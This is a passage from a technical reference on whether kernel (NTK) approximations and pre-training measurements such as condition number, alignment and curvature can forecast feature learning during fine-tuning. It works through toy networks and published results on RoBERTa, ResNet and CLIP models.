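Here β is the feature's coefficient after pretraining, and c is the overall scale of the initial weights before pretraining. The relative scale r runs from −1, when all of that scale is in the output layer, to 1, when all of it is in the first layer. If the new task needs a coefficient much smaller than s, the feature trains lazily. If it needs a much larger one, training favours solutions that use few features, which counts as feature learning in this model.

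A single fine-tuning run can be lazy for the features it reuses and rich for the features it adds. For example, with c = 0.001 and r = g = 0, a feature with a pretrained coefficient of 1 has s ≈ 2, while a feature that pretraining never used has s = 0.004. If the new task requires a coefficient of 0.1 on both, only the first trains lazily.

Large values of c or g make every feature lazy and erase the influence of pretraining. A kernel fit would then match fine-tuning closely, even though neither benefits from pretraining. When r is near −1 and g is small, feature learning occurs but depends little on pretraining. Anguita and colleagues prove that no setting gives both full reuse of old features and the strongest preference for using few features.

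One test of these ideas used a ResNet, an image-recognition network, pretrained on 98 classes of CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned on the other two. Shrinking the early layers before pretraining improved accuracy after fine-tuning, and so did shrinking the final layer before fine-tuning, at intermediate sample sizes. The final layer's activations came to occupy fewer dimensions, mostly ones the pretrained model already used. The results did not always follow the order of the shrinkage factors, and the experiments did not control how many features the two tasks shared.

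The formula for s also shows a limit on what a kernel fit can forecast. In this model, r does not affect the function the network learns in pretraining. When g is zero, the kernel at the start of fine-tuning gives each feature a weight of s, and changing r multiplies every s by the same factor. Multiplying all the weights by the same factor does not change the predictions of a kernel fit without a penalty, so in this case the predictions do not depend on r.

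Moving r from 0 to −0.99 does change fine-tuning. It lowers s for the pretrained feature from 2 to 0.02, so a needed coefficient of 0.1 goes from well below s to well above it. Two networks can therefore have identical pretrained predictions and identical kernel fits, while only one of them stays in the kernel regime. The size of the kernel's entries distinguishes the two before fine-tuning, because the entries are a hundred times smaller in the network that learns features.

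## What can be measured before any training

The kernel gap, the linearization test and the kernel distance all require a fine-tuned model. Before fine-tuning, a forecaster has only the pretrained model, the labelled examples and the kernel fit. The forecaster can guess the fine-tuned score and subtract the kernel fit's score from it, or compute another quantity at the pretrained weights.

### Substitutes for the fine-tuned score

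The simplest substitute for the fine-tuned accuracy is the accuracy the engineer needs. If the kernel fit reaches it, fine-tuning may be unnecessary. If the fit falls short, fine-tuning may fall just as short. On SST-5, a task of grading film reviews on a five-point scale, the 64-shot kernel fit scored 46.0% and fine-tuning scored 45.8%. An engineer who needed 90% would have measured a gap of 44 points before training, and fine-tuning would have closed none of it.

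A published score at least shows what some fine-tuned model achieved, but it depends on the model, the prompt and the number of training examples. A mismatch in any of these shifts the estimated gap between the fine-tuned and kernel scores. In the results of Malladi and colleagues, subtracting the 16-shot kernel score on MNLI from the 64-shot fine-tuned score gives a gap of 15.7 points, when the real 16-shot gap was 6.2. On Subj, the same mistake gives 4.3 points instead of −0.1.

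A published score usually comes from a different training sample, even when the set-up is identical. On 16-shot RTE, fine-tuning and the kernel fit both averaged 60.0%, with spreads of 5.5 and 4.7 points respectively. If these spreads are standard deviations and the samples are independent, the difference between one fine-tuning run and one kernel fit has a standard deviation of about 7 points, even though the averages are equal.

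A short trial run avoids these mismatches but makes training look more linear than it is. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* points out that ordinary and linearized training always start out close together, and that training counts as lazy only if they stay close until the end. For example, the two-weight network f = abx passes through slope 1.21 on its way from slope 1 to slope 4. A trial run that stopped there would look just like a finished run with the label 1.21, and its kernel distance would be 0.21 instead of the eventual 3.0.

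A complete run on fewer examples is probably a better use of the same compute. In Malladi and colleagues' SGD runs, the largest 16-shot gaps were on TREC (24.3 points), SNLI (7.9), MPQA (6.9) and MNLI (6.2). TREC, SNLI and MNLI also had the largest gaps at 64-shot, where fine-tuning took four times as many steps. The 16-shot runs were less predictive for MPQA, whose gap shrank to 3.6 points, and for QNLI, whose gap grew from 2.0 to 5.5.

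### What the pretrained weights can provide

The table lists six quantities that can be measured without fine-tuning. The vector r contains the pretrained model's errors on the training examples, Y − f(X; θ₀). K is the kernel matrix on those examples, μᵢ are its eigenvalues, and σ is the penalty in the kernel fit. Df and D²f are the first and second derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters.

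| Quantity | Formula | Cost once K is available | What it might predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized cross-validation | training error ÷ (average of σ/(σ + μᵢ))² | Eigenvalues of K | Test error of the kernel fit |
| Alignment | rᵀKr / (‖K‖‖r‖²) | One matrix-vector product | Early training speed, accuracy |
| Condition number | (μ_max + σ)/(μ_min + σ) | Two eigenvalues | Loss and accuracy |
| Smallest parameter change | rᵀK⁻¹r | One linear solve | How far the linear model must move |
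| Curvature ratio | ‖r‖·‖D²f‖/‖Df‖² | A search over directions in weight space | Whether the gradient features stay fixed |
| Initial kernel change | (dK/dt)/K | One Hessian-vector product per output | How fast the gradient features start to change |

How hard a task is to learn doesn't determine how much the features change, so a good predictor of accuracy may not predict feature change well.

### Predicting accuracy

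Generalized cross-validation estimates the kernel fit's test error from its training error. The training error alone is far too optimistic, because a fit with a weak penalty can match almost any labels. Along each eigenvector of K, the fit leaves a fraction σ/(σ + μᵢ) of the initial error. The formula divides the training error by the square of the average fraction, so if the average is 0.1, the estimated test error is 100 times the training error.

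*More Than a Toy* (Wei, Hu and Steinhardt, 2022) tested the estimate on kernels from image-recognition networks. For each of five pairings of a dataset with a network, the researchers varied the number of training images and the penalty. The estimate's correlation with the measured test error ranged from 0.979 to 0.999. For an estimate based on the eigenvalues alone, the correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.98, even though the researchers had tuned two of its constants to fit the results.

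These estimates are for the kernel fit, and fine-tuning can do much better. On Food-101, a set of photographs of dishes, kernel regression misclassified 21.3% of the test images and fine-tuning misclassified 15.3%. On Flowers-102, kernel regression misclassified 7.0% and fine-tuning 5.6%. The estimates are also of squared error rather than the share of wrong answers. They have less theoretical support when there are few examples, because the error bound that Wei and colleagues prove shrinks only with the square root of the number of examples and grows as the penalty weakens.

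Their experiments also show why the labels matter. For a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, pretraining made the kernel's eigenvalues decay more slowly, which by itself makes regression harder. But the pretrained kernel's leading eigenvectors matched the labels better, and this more than made up for the slower decay. At the fitted rates, ten times as many images would cut the test error by about 25% with the pretrained kernel and 3% with a random network's kernel.

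Alignment measures this match directly. It is high if examples with similar errors also have similar gradients. Deshpande, Achille and colleagues (2021), in *A linearized framework and a new benchmark for model selection for fine-tuning*, explain that rᵀKr determines how fast the squared error falls at the start of training. They also show that a small rᵀK⁻¹r implies a fast start:

‖r‖²/(rᵀKr) ≤ rᵀK⁻¹r/‖r‖².

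The reverse does not hold. Suppose K is diagonal with entries 100 and 0.01, and both errors are 1. Training corrects the first error quickly, so it starts fast, but it corrects the second ten thousand times more slowly. Alignment is still 0.5 because the large entry dominates it.

Deshpande and colleagues used alignment to choose among 30 pretrained image models for a given task, with the labels in place of r. On average, their method found the model with the best fine-tuned accuracy in fewer than seven tries. A version that compares the model's activations instead of its gradients takes less compute and ranked the models better than any other method they tested. However, they compared models on a fixed task, while a forecast about tasks has to compare tasks for a fixed model. They also didn't check whether the features changed.

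The gradient version was also slow. Deshpande and colleagues used only one layer's gradients, projected them to 10,000 numbers and used at most 25 images per class. In the 20-shot setting, scoring all 30 models still took about 15 times as long as fine-tuning one standard model, or roughly half a fine-tuning run per model. Scoring all 30 using the version with activations took about as long as one fine-tuning run.

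Researchers also use alignment to judge whether a task needs new features. They argue that a network can learn a well-aligned task with its existing kernel, but can't learn a poorly aligned one efficiently unless the kernel changes. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, tested a version of this argument on handwritten digits. They pretrained networks on data in which some digits were rare, then continued training with reinforcement learning that rewarded each correct answer.

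When the pretraining data was more uneven, alignment on the rare digits was lower and the network took longer to learn them. But training also changed fewer of the parameters, so low alignment did not come with any obvious sign of larger internal change. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that such networks leave the lazy regime only after prolonged training. If so, low alignment can't forecast feature learning unless the forecaster also knows how long training will last. They extend the idea to language models learning mathematics, but they plot alignment only for the digits.

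### The condition-number experiment

The condition number of the kernel is the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest, after adding σ to both. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues proposed using it to predict how well fine-tuning will go. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base with LoRA for ten epochs (passes through the training data) on CoLA, SST-2, Yelp reviews and IMDb reviews. For each dataset, they computed the kernel on 32 training examples, with σ fixed at 0.0001. They repeated this for several choices of which attention matrices (query, key or value) to train.

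| | CoLA | SST-2 | IMDb | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition number: layer 0, query and value | 11,618 | 5,195 | 179 | 274 |
| Condition number: layers 0 and 11, query and value | 9,490 | 6,413 | 5,899 | 4,167 |
| Condition number: layers 0, 5 and 11, query and value | 7,503 | 6,792 | 1,277 | 1,336 |
| Condition number: layers 0, 5 and 11, key | 2,320 | 451 | 10 | 39 |
| Evaluation loss, layers 0 and 11 | 0.529 | 0.392 | 0.272 | 0.260 |
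| Accuracy, layers 0 and 11 | 73.15 | 82.79 | 89.50 | 88.24 |

With layers 0 and 11 trained, the four tasks rank in the same order by condition number as by evaluation loss, a correlation Rahimi Afzal and colleagues call perfect. A lower condition number does not always go with higher accuracy in this setting, because IMDb has both a higher condition number and higher accuracy than Yelp. In the other three settings, IMDb has the lower condition number of the two, so the ranking matches accuracy but not loss.

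CoLA has the worst condition number and SST-2 the second worst in every setting, which is some evidence for the method. But four tasks have only 24 possible orders, and matching either loss or accuracy counts as success, which makes a chance match more likely. Only the order of IMDb and Yelp changes between settings.

The pattern mostly does not hold within a single task. On IMDb, changing which weights were trained moved the condition number from 10 to 5,899, while accuracy stayed between 89.49% and 89.56%. The setting with the highest condition number had slightly the highest accuracy on Yelp and the lowest evaluation loss on CoLA. SST-2 was the only task where accuracy fell steadily, from 83.60% to 82.68%, as the condition number rose. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues respond that changing which weights are trained also changes the appropriate σ, which they kept fixed, so only comparisons with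 the same trained weights are fair.

Theory also gives reasons to doubt the condition number. It doesn't depend on the labels, so shuffling them would leave it unchanged while making the task impossible to learn. In these experiments, the smallest eigenvalue was nearly always close to zero, so the condition number mainly tracked the largest eigenvalue divided by σ. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues motivate the measure with upper and lower bounds on the training error. When the smallest eigenvalue is zero, the upper bound is the error of a model that always outputs zero. Increasing the largest eigenvalue reduces the lower bound, so the bounds give no reason to expect that increase to raise the loss.

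The condition number also depends on which 32 examples are chosen. In a test with only the key matrix of layer 11, five random draws gave condition numbers from 25.8 to 36.9. A similar relative spread in the table would be enough to reverse the order of CoLA and SST-2, or of IMDb and Yelp, when query and value matrices in layers 0, 5 and 11 are trained. Among text-generating models, the order of condition numbers matched accuracy on three tasks with GPT-2, but with OPT-125M, IMDb had a lower condition number than Yelp (210 against 310) even though its accuracy was 12 points worse.

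*Explaining and Predicting Fine-Tuning in Large Models via Linearization*, a workshop abstract on the same approach, calls the condition number "a reliable predictor of downstream performance". The table supports a weaker claim, that when the same weights were trained, the condition number distinguished tasks whose accuracies differed by several points.

The method's clearest advantage is speed. With the key matrices of layers 0, 5 and 11 as the trainable parameters, computing the kernel on Yelp took 245 seconds, while fine-tuning took 46,096 seconds, or nearly 13 hours. On CoLA, the dataset with the shortest fine-tuning run, the times were 33 and 187 seconds. Much of the time saved comes from using 32 examples however large the dataset is. A kernel fit to all of Yelp would need gradients for every review and an inner product for every pair of reviews.

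### Predicting whether the gradient features will change

A forecast of feature change needs a quantity that depends on scale, because the kernel's size affects whether the features change, as in the theory of Anguita and colleagues. Alignment does not depend on the kernel's size, and multiplying the kernel and the penalty by the same number changes neither the kernel fit's correction nor the cross-validation estimate. For f = abx, alignment is also 1 whether the label is 1.21 or 4, although the kernel changes far more when the label is 4.

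One such measurement is the length of the smallest parameter change that would make the linear model fit the training examples exactly. Its square is rᵀK⁻¹r. For f = abx starting from a = b = 1, K is 2 on the training example, and r is 0.21 for the first label and 3 for the second. The squared lengths are therefore 0.022 and 4.5, and the lengths are about 0.15 and 2.1. The linear approximation has to hold over a much longer distance in the second case.

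This quantity never falls when more examples are added, because the linear model has more to fit. Wei and colleagues varied the training set and the penalty, and found that a measure based on the length of the solution had correlations of −0.48 to −0.79 with test error. The measure rose with more data while the error fell. Comparisons between tasks should therefore use the same number of examples.

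A single wrong label can also dominate rᵀK⁻¹r. Suppose two nearly identical reviews each have a kernel entry of 1 with themselves and 0.99 with each other. If both errors are 1, rᵀK⁻¹r is about 1. If one label is wrong, so that the errors are 1 and −1, it is 200. The actual kernel fit uses a penalty, so its parameters change much less. With σ = 0.1, the squared length of its parameter change is rᵀ(K + σI)⁻¹K(K + σI)⁻¹r, which is 1.7 with the wrong label.

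A long move does no harm if the gradients stay constant along the way, so curvature matters too. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* compares two effects of one small training step: the relative fall in the loss and the relative change in the gradients. Training is lazy if the loss falls substantially before the gradients change much. For squared error, this leads to the condition that the curvature ratio

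‖r‖·‖D²f‖/‖Df‖²

be much smaller than 1. Here ‖Df‖² is the largest eigenvalue of K, and ‖D²f‖ is the fastest rate at which the gradients can change as the weights move. For f = abx, ‖Df‖² is 2 and ‖D²f‖ is 1, so the ratio is 0.105 for the label 1.21 and 1.5 for the label 4.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a large ratio doesn't establish that the features will change. A small ratio doesn't fully guarantee that they will stay fixed, because the paper's bound on the departure from linear training grows with the square of the training time. The ratio is also hard to compute. For a model with 125 million parameters, the second derivative of a single output has about 16 quadrillion entries, and computing ‖D²f‖ requires searching for the direction in which the second derivative is largest.

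Training moves the weights in one direction at a time, so it is easier to measure the curvature in the direction of the first step. Let v = Σ rᵢ∇f(xᵢ), which is the direction gradient descent takes for squared error, and let H(x) be the matrix of second derivatives of the output on x. The kernel then starts to change at the rate

dK(x, x′)/dt = ⟨H(x)v, ∇f(x′)⟩ + ⟨∇f(x), H(x′)v⟩.

Differentiating the gradient once more in the direction v gives each Hessian-vector product H(x)v without forming H(x), and takes a few times as long as an ordinary backward pass. For a two-class task in the 16-shot setting, 32 products are enough. Taking a tiny training step and recomputing the kernel gives nearly the same answer. The direction v should match the planned optimiser, so for the early steps of Adam it would use the signs of the loss gradient.

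For f = abx, dK/dt is 4r and K is 2, so the kernel's relative rate of change is 2r. That is 0.42 for the label 1.21 and 6 for the label 4. A kernel that changes quickly may still change little overall if training finishes quickly, so the rate has to be compared with how fast the error shrinks. The error's relative rate of decrease is rᵀKr/‖r‖², which is 2 here. Dividing the kernel's rate by the error's rate gives 0.21 and 3.0, which are exactly the kernel distances after fine-tuning.

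The division matters when the starting weights differ. The last column below uses the earlier example with a = 10 and b = 1, where training raises the slope from 10 to 13.

| | From slope 1 to 1.21 | From slope 1 to 4 | From slope 10 to 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest parameter change, rᵀK⁻¹r | 0.022 | 4.5 | 0.089 |
| Curvature ratio | 0.105 | 1.5 | 0.030 |
| Initial relative rate of kernel change | 0.42 | 6 | 1.19 |
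| The same rate divided by the error's rate | 0.21 | 3.0 | 0.012 |
| Kernel distance after fine-tuning | 0.21 | 3.0 | 0.013 |

The kernel changes least in the last case. The curvature ratio and the divided rate rank that case lowest, but the smallest parameter change and the undivided rate rank it above the first case.

The first step can still be a poor guide to the rest of training. In the network f = a(w·x), which switches from outputting x₁ to outputting x₂, both nonzero entries of the kernel matrix initially shrink at the same relative rate. By the end of training, the entry for the first point has halved but the entry for the second has doubled, so extrapolating from the initial rate would give the wrong direction for the second entry.

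The same network shows that these quantities concern the gradient features and not the hidden activations. Its curvature ratio is 0.71 and its smallest parameter change is 1.5, both lower than for f = abx going to slope 4, yet it is the only one of the two networks that ends up with a new hidden feature. Neither Malladi and colleagues nor Rahimi Afzal and colleagues measured the curvature ratio or the initial kernel change on their language tasks, so how well either quantity would forecast the kernel distance there is still an open question.

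## What a kernel gap does and does not show

Forecasting feature learning from a kernel gap requires inferring that training departs from kernel behaviour, and then that this departure produces new features. The first inference is sound if the kernel fit reasonably approximates training with a fixed kernel. The second fails even in very small networks. On the 14 language tasks, the size of the gap was only loosely related to how much the kernel changed.

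### When a gap rules out kernel behaviour

A kernel gap rules out kernel behaviour only if the kernel matches the optimiser and the regression finds the solution that training would have reached. These conditions can fail badly. For example, the 57-point gap on TREC with the asymmetric kernel was probably caused by its solver.

Less obvious failures are also possible. *On the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel of Standard Finite-Width Convolutional Neural Network* (2020) compared AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, with its linearized version. With identical training settings, the linearized network was about 25 percentage points less accurate. Reducing its weight decay, a setting that pulls weights towards zero, cut the difference to about 18 points. The linearized network still had very low accuracy on its training images, so some of the remaining 18 points may also come from poor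 fitting.

Training accuracy is worth checking before anyone interprets a kernel gap. If the kernel fit gets many training examples wrong, the penalty is probably too strong or the solver is faulty, and the fit's test score is weak evidence about the gradient features.

### A gap without new features

A network can leave kernel behaviour, and beat the kernel fit, just by rescaling the features it already has. Take a network with two inputs and two hidden units:

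f(x) = a₁b₁x₁ + a₂b₂x₂

The hidden units compute b₁x₁ and b₂x₂. Suppose pretraining ends with all four weights at 1, so the network outputs x₁ + x₂. The correct output on the new task is 10x₁ + x₂, and the only training example is x = (2, 1), with label 21.

The kernel at the pretrained weights is 2x₁x₁′ + 2x₂x₂′. Its entry for the training example with itself is 10, and the pretrained model's error there is 21 − 3 = 18. With σ set to zero, the kernel fit is

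f_K(x) = x₁ + x₂ + (18/10)(4x₁ + 2x₂) = 8.2x₁ + 4.6x₂.

In fine-tuning, each weight grows in proportion to its own size and to its input. The first input is twice the second, so with very small steps the coefficient of x₁ stays equal to the square of the coefficient of x₂. Training stops when the output reaches 21, and the learned function is then 9x₁ + 3x₂.

On the test points (1, 0) and (0, 1), the mean squared error is 2.5 for the fine-tuned network and 8.1 for the kernel fit. The kernel distance is 5.0, above the cut-off of 2.0. But the hidden units still compute multiples of x₁ and x₂. Fine-tuning had a lower error because it put more of the change into the one coefficient that needed it, while the kernel fit spread the change more evenly.

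Lippl and Lindsey (2023) studied this preference in *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*, using the kind of network that Anguita and colleagues later analysed. Both teams found that a feature trains lazily if the new task needs a coefficient much smaller than the pretrained one, and that fine-tuning favours solutions with few features if the task needs coefficients much larger than the pretrained ones.

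Between these extremes, fine-tuning is biased toward pretrained features and toward using only a few of them. Lippl and Lindsey call this "nested feature selection" and distinguish it from both the lazy regime and ordinary feature learning. A task in this regime could produce a kernel gap even if the pretrained model already has every feature the task requires.

They found signs of the same behaviour in larger image networks. With a ResNet-18 and the same kind of CIFAR-100 split that Anguita and colleagues later used, shrinking the weights before fine-tuning improved accuracy. After this fine-tuning, the activations occupied fewer dimensions, nearly all of which the pretrained network had already used. A vision transformer showed the same pattern without shrinking.

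Counting the dimensions that activations occupy could help explain a kernel gap. If fine-tuning mainly selects features the pretrained model already has, the activations should occupy fewer dimensions, nearly all shared with the pretrained model. New features should show up as dimensions that the two models don't share. However, the count doesn't identify what the dimensions represent, and Lippl and Lindsey did not test language models.

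### A changed kernel without a gap

A good kernel fit also does not show that the features stayed the same. Malladi and colleagues call a good fit necessary but not sufficient for kernel behaviour, and the network f = a(w·x) replaced its only hidden feature even though its kernel gap was zero.

The two-coefficient network above can also produce a negative gap. Suppose the correct output is 8x₁ + 5x₂ instead of 10x₁ + x₂. The training label is still 21, so fine-tuning and the kernel fit give the same answers as before, and the kernel changes by the same amount. But the kernel fit's test error is now 0.1, while the fine-tuned network's is still 2.5. The gap depends on both how large the change in the network is and whether it suits the task.

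Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (*What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, 2021) found the same thing in real image networks trained from random weights. For each task, they replaced the CIFAR-10 labels with the signs of an eigenvector of the network's initial kernel. The linearized networks did much better on these tasks than the ordinary ones.

This happened because the kernel became much better aligned with the training labels during training, which let the network fit them quickly. To isolate this effect, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on one of the eigenvector tasks and compared linear models using the network's kernel before and after training. The model with the trained kernel learned the training labels faster but was much less accurate on test images, with accuracy about as low as the network's. A forecaster who looked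 only for positive gaps would have missed this large change in the gradient features.

### The 90% rule against the measured kernel distances

The published results on the 14 language tasks allow a rough test of the forecast. The test flags a task if the kernel fit scores less than 90% of the fine-tuned score, then checks whether the kernel distance exceeded 2.0. Malladi and colleagues did not publish this comparison, so the percentages below were calculated for this reference from their average scores. They applied the 90% criterion to each training sample separately. All runs used SGD and a prompt.

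| Task | Fit ÷ fine-tuned, 16-shot | Kernel distance, 16-shot | Fit ÷ fine-tuned, 64-shot | Kernel distance, 64-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 99.2% | 0.39 | 99.4% | 0.66 |
| SST-5 | 97.8% | 0.70 | 100.4% | 0.97 |
| MR | 101.8% | 0.14 | 100.9% | 0.37 |
| CR | 99.9% | 0.32 | 99.4% | 0.66 |
| MPQA | 91.7% | 0.56 | 95.8% | 0.44 |
| Subj | 100.1% | 0.60 | 98.4% | 1.04 |
| TREC | 69.7% | 2.87 | 83.5% | 9.63 |
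| AG News | 97.5% | 3.52 | 98.6% | 1.74 |
| MNLI | 89.5% | 1.26 | 87.9% | 1.62 |
| SNLI | 88.0% | 0.58 | 84.7% | 0.75 |
| QNLI | 96.8% | 0.67 | 92.4% | 0.89 |
| RTE | 100.0% | 0.40 | 96.5% | 1.04 |
| MRPC | 99.3% | 0.65 | 95.7% | 1.41 |
| QQP | 93.7% | 0.79 | 96.0% | 1.00 |

The rule flags TREC, MNLI and SNLI at both 16-shot and 64-shot, but of these only TREC has a kernel distance above 2.0. The rule also misses AG News at 16-shot. It is right on 11 of the 14 tasks at 16-shot and 12 at 64-shot. Always predicting "no change" would have been right on 12 and 13.

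The success on TREC is also weak evidence. Flagging three tasks at random would have included TREC 21% of the time.

Ranking the tasks by each measure avoids both cut-offs. The rank correlation between the kernel gap and the kernel distance is 0.60 at 16-shot and 0.44 at 64-shot, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Without TREC, it drops to 0.52 and 0.30. The relationship may be real, but with so few tasks the 64-shot figures could well be due to chance.

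The share of the gain that the kernel reproduced is no better as a sign that the kernel changed. MPQA has one of the five lowest shares at 64-shot, yet its kernel changed less than that of any other task except MR.

Some of the flags are also within the noise. At 16-shot, the kernel fit missed the 90% mark by 0.3 points on MNLI and 1.3 points on SNLI. If the published spreads are standard deviations and the errors are independent, the standard errors of those shortfalls are about 1.7 and 1.5 points. The flags for TREC at both sizes and SNLI at 64-shot are much less likely to be due to noise.

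The test favors the forecaster because it uses the fine-tuned score, which nobody has before training. It may also count some correct forecasts as wrong, because Malladi and colleagues did not examine the hidden activations or look for new mechanisms. The test counts MNLI and SNLI as false alarms, but fine-tuning may have given the model new hidden features on both.

### AG News: a good fit with a changed kernel

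On AG News at 16-shot, the kernel fit was only 2.1 points behind fine-tuning, but the average kernel distance was 3.52. The spread across the five training samples was 4.44, larger than the average. Four samples with a distance of about 1.5 and one with 11.5 would give roughly these figures, so a typical run may have stayed below the cut-off. At 64-shot, the average distance was 1.74.

The results with Adam are harder to dismiss. At 64-shot, the symmetric sign kernel scored 85.9%, close to fine-tuning's 86.8%, but the linearized model averaged 67.5%, slightly worse than the pretrained model's 68.7%. The pretrained gradient features could solve the task, but fine-tuning evidently solved it differently.

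Malladi and colleagues blame the large learning rate, but they did not test this by rerunning the task with smaller ones. If they are right, the forecast has a problem, because a kernel fit has no learning rate. The same score would have to forecast both a small-rate run that keeps its gradient features and a large-rate run that changes them.

The learning rate might also explain the spread with SGD. Malladi and colleagues chose the rate separately for each training sample, from values that differed by up to a factor of 100. A single sample with an unusually high rate could have contributed most of the average kernel distance.

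### SNLI: a poor linear approximation with a fixed kernel

SNLI shows the opposite combination. Fine-tuning with Adam at 64-shot raised accuracy from 49.8% to 76.9%, but the linearized model reached only 56.9%, recovering 26% of the gain. The kernel distance was 0.62, which is low enough for the features to count as fixed.

One possible reason is that accuracy depends only on which class has the highest score. Suppose the linearized model adds 3 to the score for "Maybe" on every pair of sentences. It then gets a pair wrong if the correct answer is another class that previously led "Maybe" by less than 3, even though the scores still separate the classes as well as before. Regression would correct this offset, but the linearization test does not. Fitting one offset per class before scoring the linearized model would show whether this happened.

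Kernel distance could also be small when the change that matters is large. Suppose the kernel entry is 101 for any two inputs of the same class and 99 for any two inputs of different classes, and fine-tuning changes these values to 104 and 96. The part of the kernel that separates the classes quadruples, from 1 to 4, but the kernel distance is only 0.03.

The cut-off of 2.0 is lenient. A kernel whose entries have almost tripled passes, and an entry that changes sign but not size contributes exactly 2.0. In the network f = abx, the linearization test still recovers 73% of the gain at a distance of 2.0.

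With Adam, the cut-off excludes no tasks, because the largest average distance at either size is 1.50. Even TREC, with 9.63 under SGD at 64-shot, has only 1.38 under Adam. Part of this difference may come from the measure, because Malladi and colleagues used the symmetric sign kernel for the Adam runs, which doesn't depend on the size of the gradients. For example, when f = abx goes from slope 1 to slope 4, the ordinary kernel distance is 3.0, but the sign kernel distance is zero.

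However, a stricter cut-off would not fix the forecast. The cut-off would have to be below 0.75 to count SNLI at 64-shot with SGD as having changed features. Ten of the 14 tasks would then count, including SST-5, Subj and AG News, where the kernel fit reached at least 98% of the fine-tuned score.

### More data can remove a flag or enlarge a gap

The flags also depend on the number of training examples. The last column below divides the kernel fit's error rate by the fine-tuned model's.

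| Task | Examples per class | Kernel gap | Fit ÷ fine-tuned | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 16 | 24.3 | 69.7% | 2.2 |
| TREC | 64 | 15.4 | 83.5% | 3.3 |
| TREC | 512 | 9.0 | 90.7% | 4.2 |
| MNLI | 16 | 6.2 | 89.5% | 1.2 |
| MNLI | 64 | 8.3 | 87.9% | 1.3 |
| MNLI | 512 | 11.0 | 86.0% | 1.5 |
| SNLI | 16 | 7.9 | 88.0% | 1.2 |
| SNLI | 64 | 11.8 | 84.7% | 1.5 |
| SNLI | 512 | 9.3 | 88.9% | 1.6 |

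TREC is no longer flagged at 512-shot, mostly because fine-tuning was already close to a perfect score. Between 64 and 512 examples per class, fine-tuning could gain only 4.0 points, while the kernel fit gained 10.4. But the kernel fell further behind in relative errors, making 2.2 times as many as fine-tuning at 16-shot and 4.2 times as many at 512-shot.

The average kernel distance on TREC also rose from 2.87 at 16-shot to 9.63 at 64-shot, while the gap shrank by 9 points. The spread at 64-shot was 13.36, so the size of the rise is very uncertain. Malladi and colleagues do not report distances at 512-shot, which would show whether the kernel changed less once the flag disappeared.

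On MNLI, both methods improved with more data, but fine-tuning improved faster. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained image networks from random weights to separate two groups of CIFAR-10 classes. Some networks far outperformed their linearized versions, but mainly on larger training sets. With few images, the networks could fit the training data without moving far from their starting weights, so the linear approximation stayed more accurate.

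A small gap on a few dozen examples doesn't show that the gap will stay small with more. On MRPC, the gap grew from 0.5 points at 16-shot to 3.6 at 64-shot and 8.5 at 512-shot. At 512-shot, the kernel fit scored 90.5% of the fine-tuned score, barely enough to avoid a flag.

### The same task with and without a prompt

Removing the prompt changes the flags more than adding data does. When a new classification layer replaces the prompt, the 90% rule at 64-shot flags eight tasks: SST-5, MR, CR, MPQA, MNLI, SNLI, QNLI and QQP. It no longer flags TREC, where the kernel fit reaches 94.4% of the fine-tuned score. Half of the 14 tasks change status, although the training texts and labels are the same. A few of these changes are narrow, such as MPQA's at 89.7%, and QQP's depends on a very noisy kernel fit.

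A forecast could still be correct for each set-up separately if fine-tuning without a prompt does change features on more tasks. The published kernel distances don't cover the runs without a prompt, so they can't show whether it does.

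## Whether the results carry over to other models and longer training

Most of the evidence so far comes from RoBERTa-base, trained on at most 512 examples per class. Those runs already took many steps (12,288 on TREC at 64-shot), so the main open question is whether the results carry over to larger models, larger datasets and tasks other than classification.

### Image models pretrained on ImageNet

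Wei and colleagues studied four residual networks (a standard type of image classifier) pretrained on ImageNet. They gave each network a new random output layer and compared three methods on a new dataset: fine-tuning the whole network with SGD, regression with the eNTK, and linear regression on the last layer's activations. The table shows the percentage of test images each method misclassified. The last column shows how much of fine-tuning's advantage over last-layer regression eNTK regression reproduced.

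| Dataset and network | Fine-tuning | Kernel | Last layer only | Share of the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 14.0 | 75% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 15.9 | 19.0 | 33.9 | 83% |
| Flowers-102, ResNet-50 | 5.6 | 7.0 | 9.7 | 66% |
| Food-101, ResNet-101 | 15.3 | 21.3 | 33.7 | 67% |

All four kernel fits reach at least 90% of the fine-tuned accuracy, so the rule that flagged TREC, MNLI and SNLI would flag none of them. The kernel still made 19% to 56% more errors than fine-tuning. Part of this gap may be due to a shortcut Wei and colleagues took, which was to compute the kernel for a single random output and reuse it for every class.

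The kernel did well on these networks even though they had no equivalent of a prompt. On the language tasks, however, replacing the prompt with a new layer usually widened the gap. The two studies differ in model, data and training method, so comparing them doesn't show why their results differ.

### CLIP models

In *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) fine-tuned three sizes of the image network from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. They used eight tasks, including recognising car models, traffic signs and satellite views, and trained for 2,000 steps per run with 128 images per step. They built the classification layer from CLIP's encodings of short text descriptions of the classes and kept it frozen, so it played much the same role as the label words in a prompt.

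Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues ran the linearization test on CLIP. Accuracy dropped a lot at every model size, and they conclude that CLIP does not show kernel behaviour. They also trained the pretrained model's linear approximation directly, which is essentially fitting a kernel model by gradient descent. Its accuracy came close to that of ordinary fine-tuning in most cases.

The paper shows these accuracies in charts, but its tables allow a rough estimate. The paper is mainly about task arithmetic, which adds together the weight changes from several fine-tuned models to make one model for all the tasks. The tables give each combined model's accuracy both as an absolute figure and as a share of single-task accuracy. Dividing the absolute figure by the share gives an approximate single-task average.

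| | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 48 | 55 | 64 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 93 | 94 | 96 |
| Linearization test | 70 | 76 | 84 |
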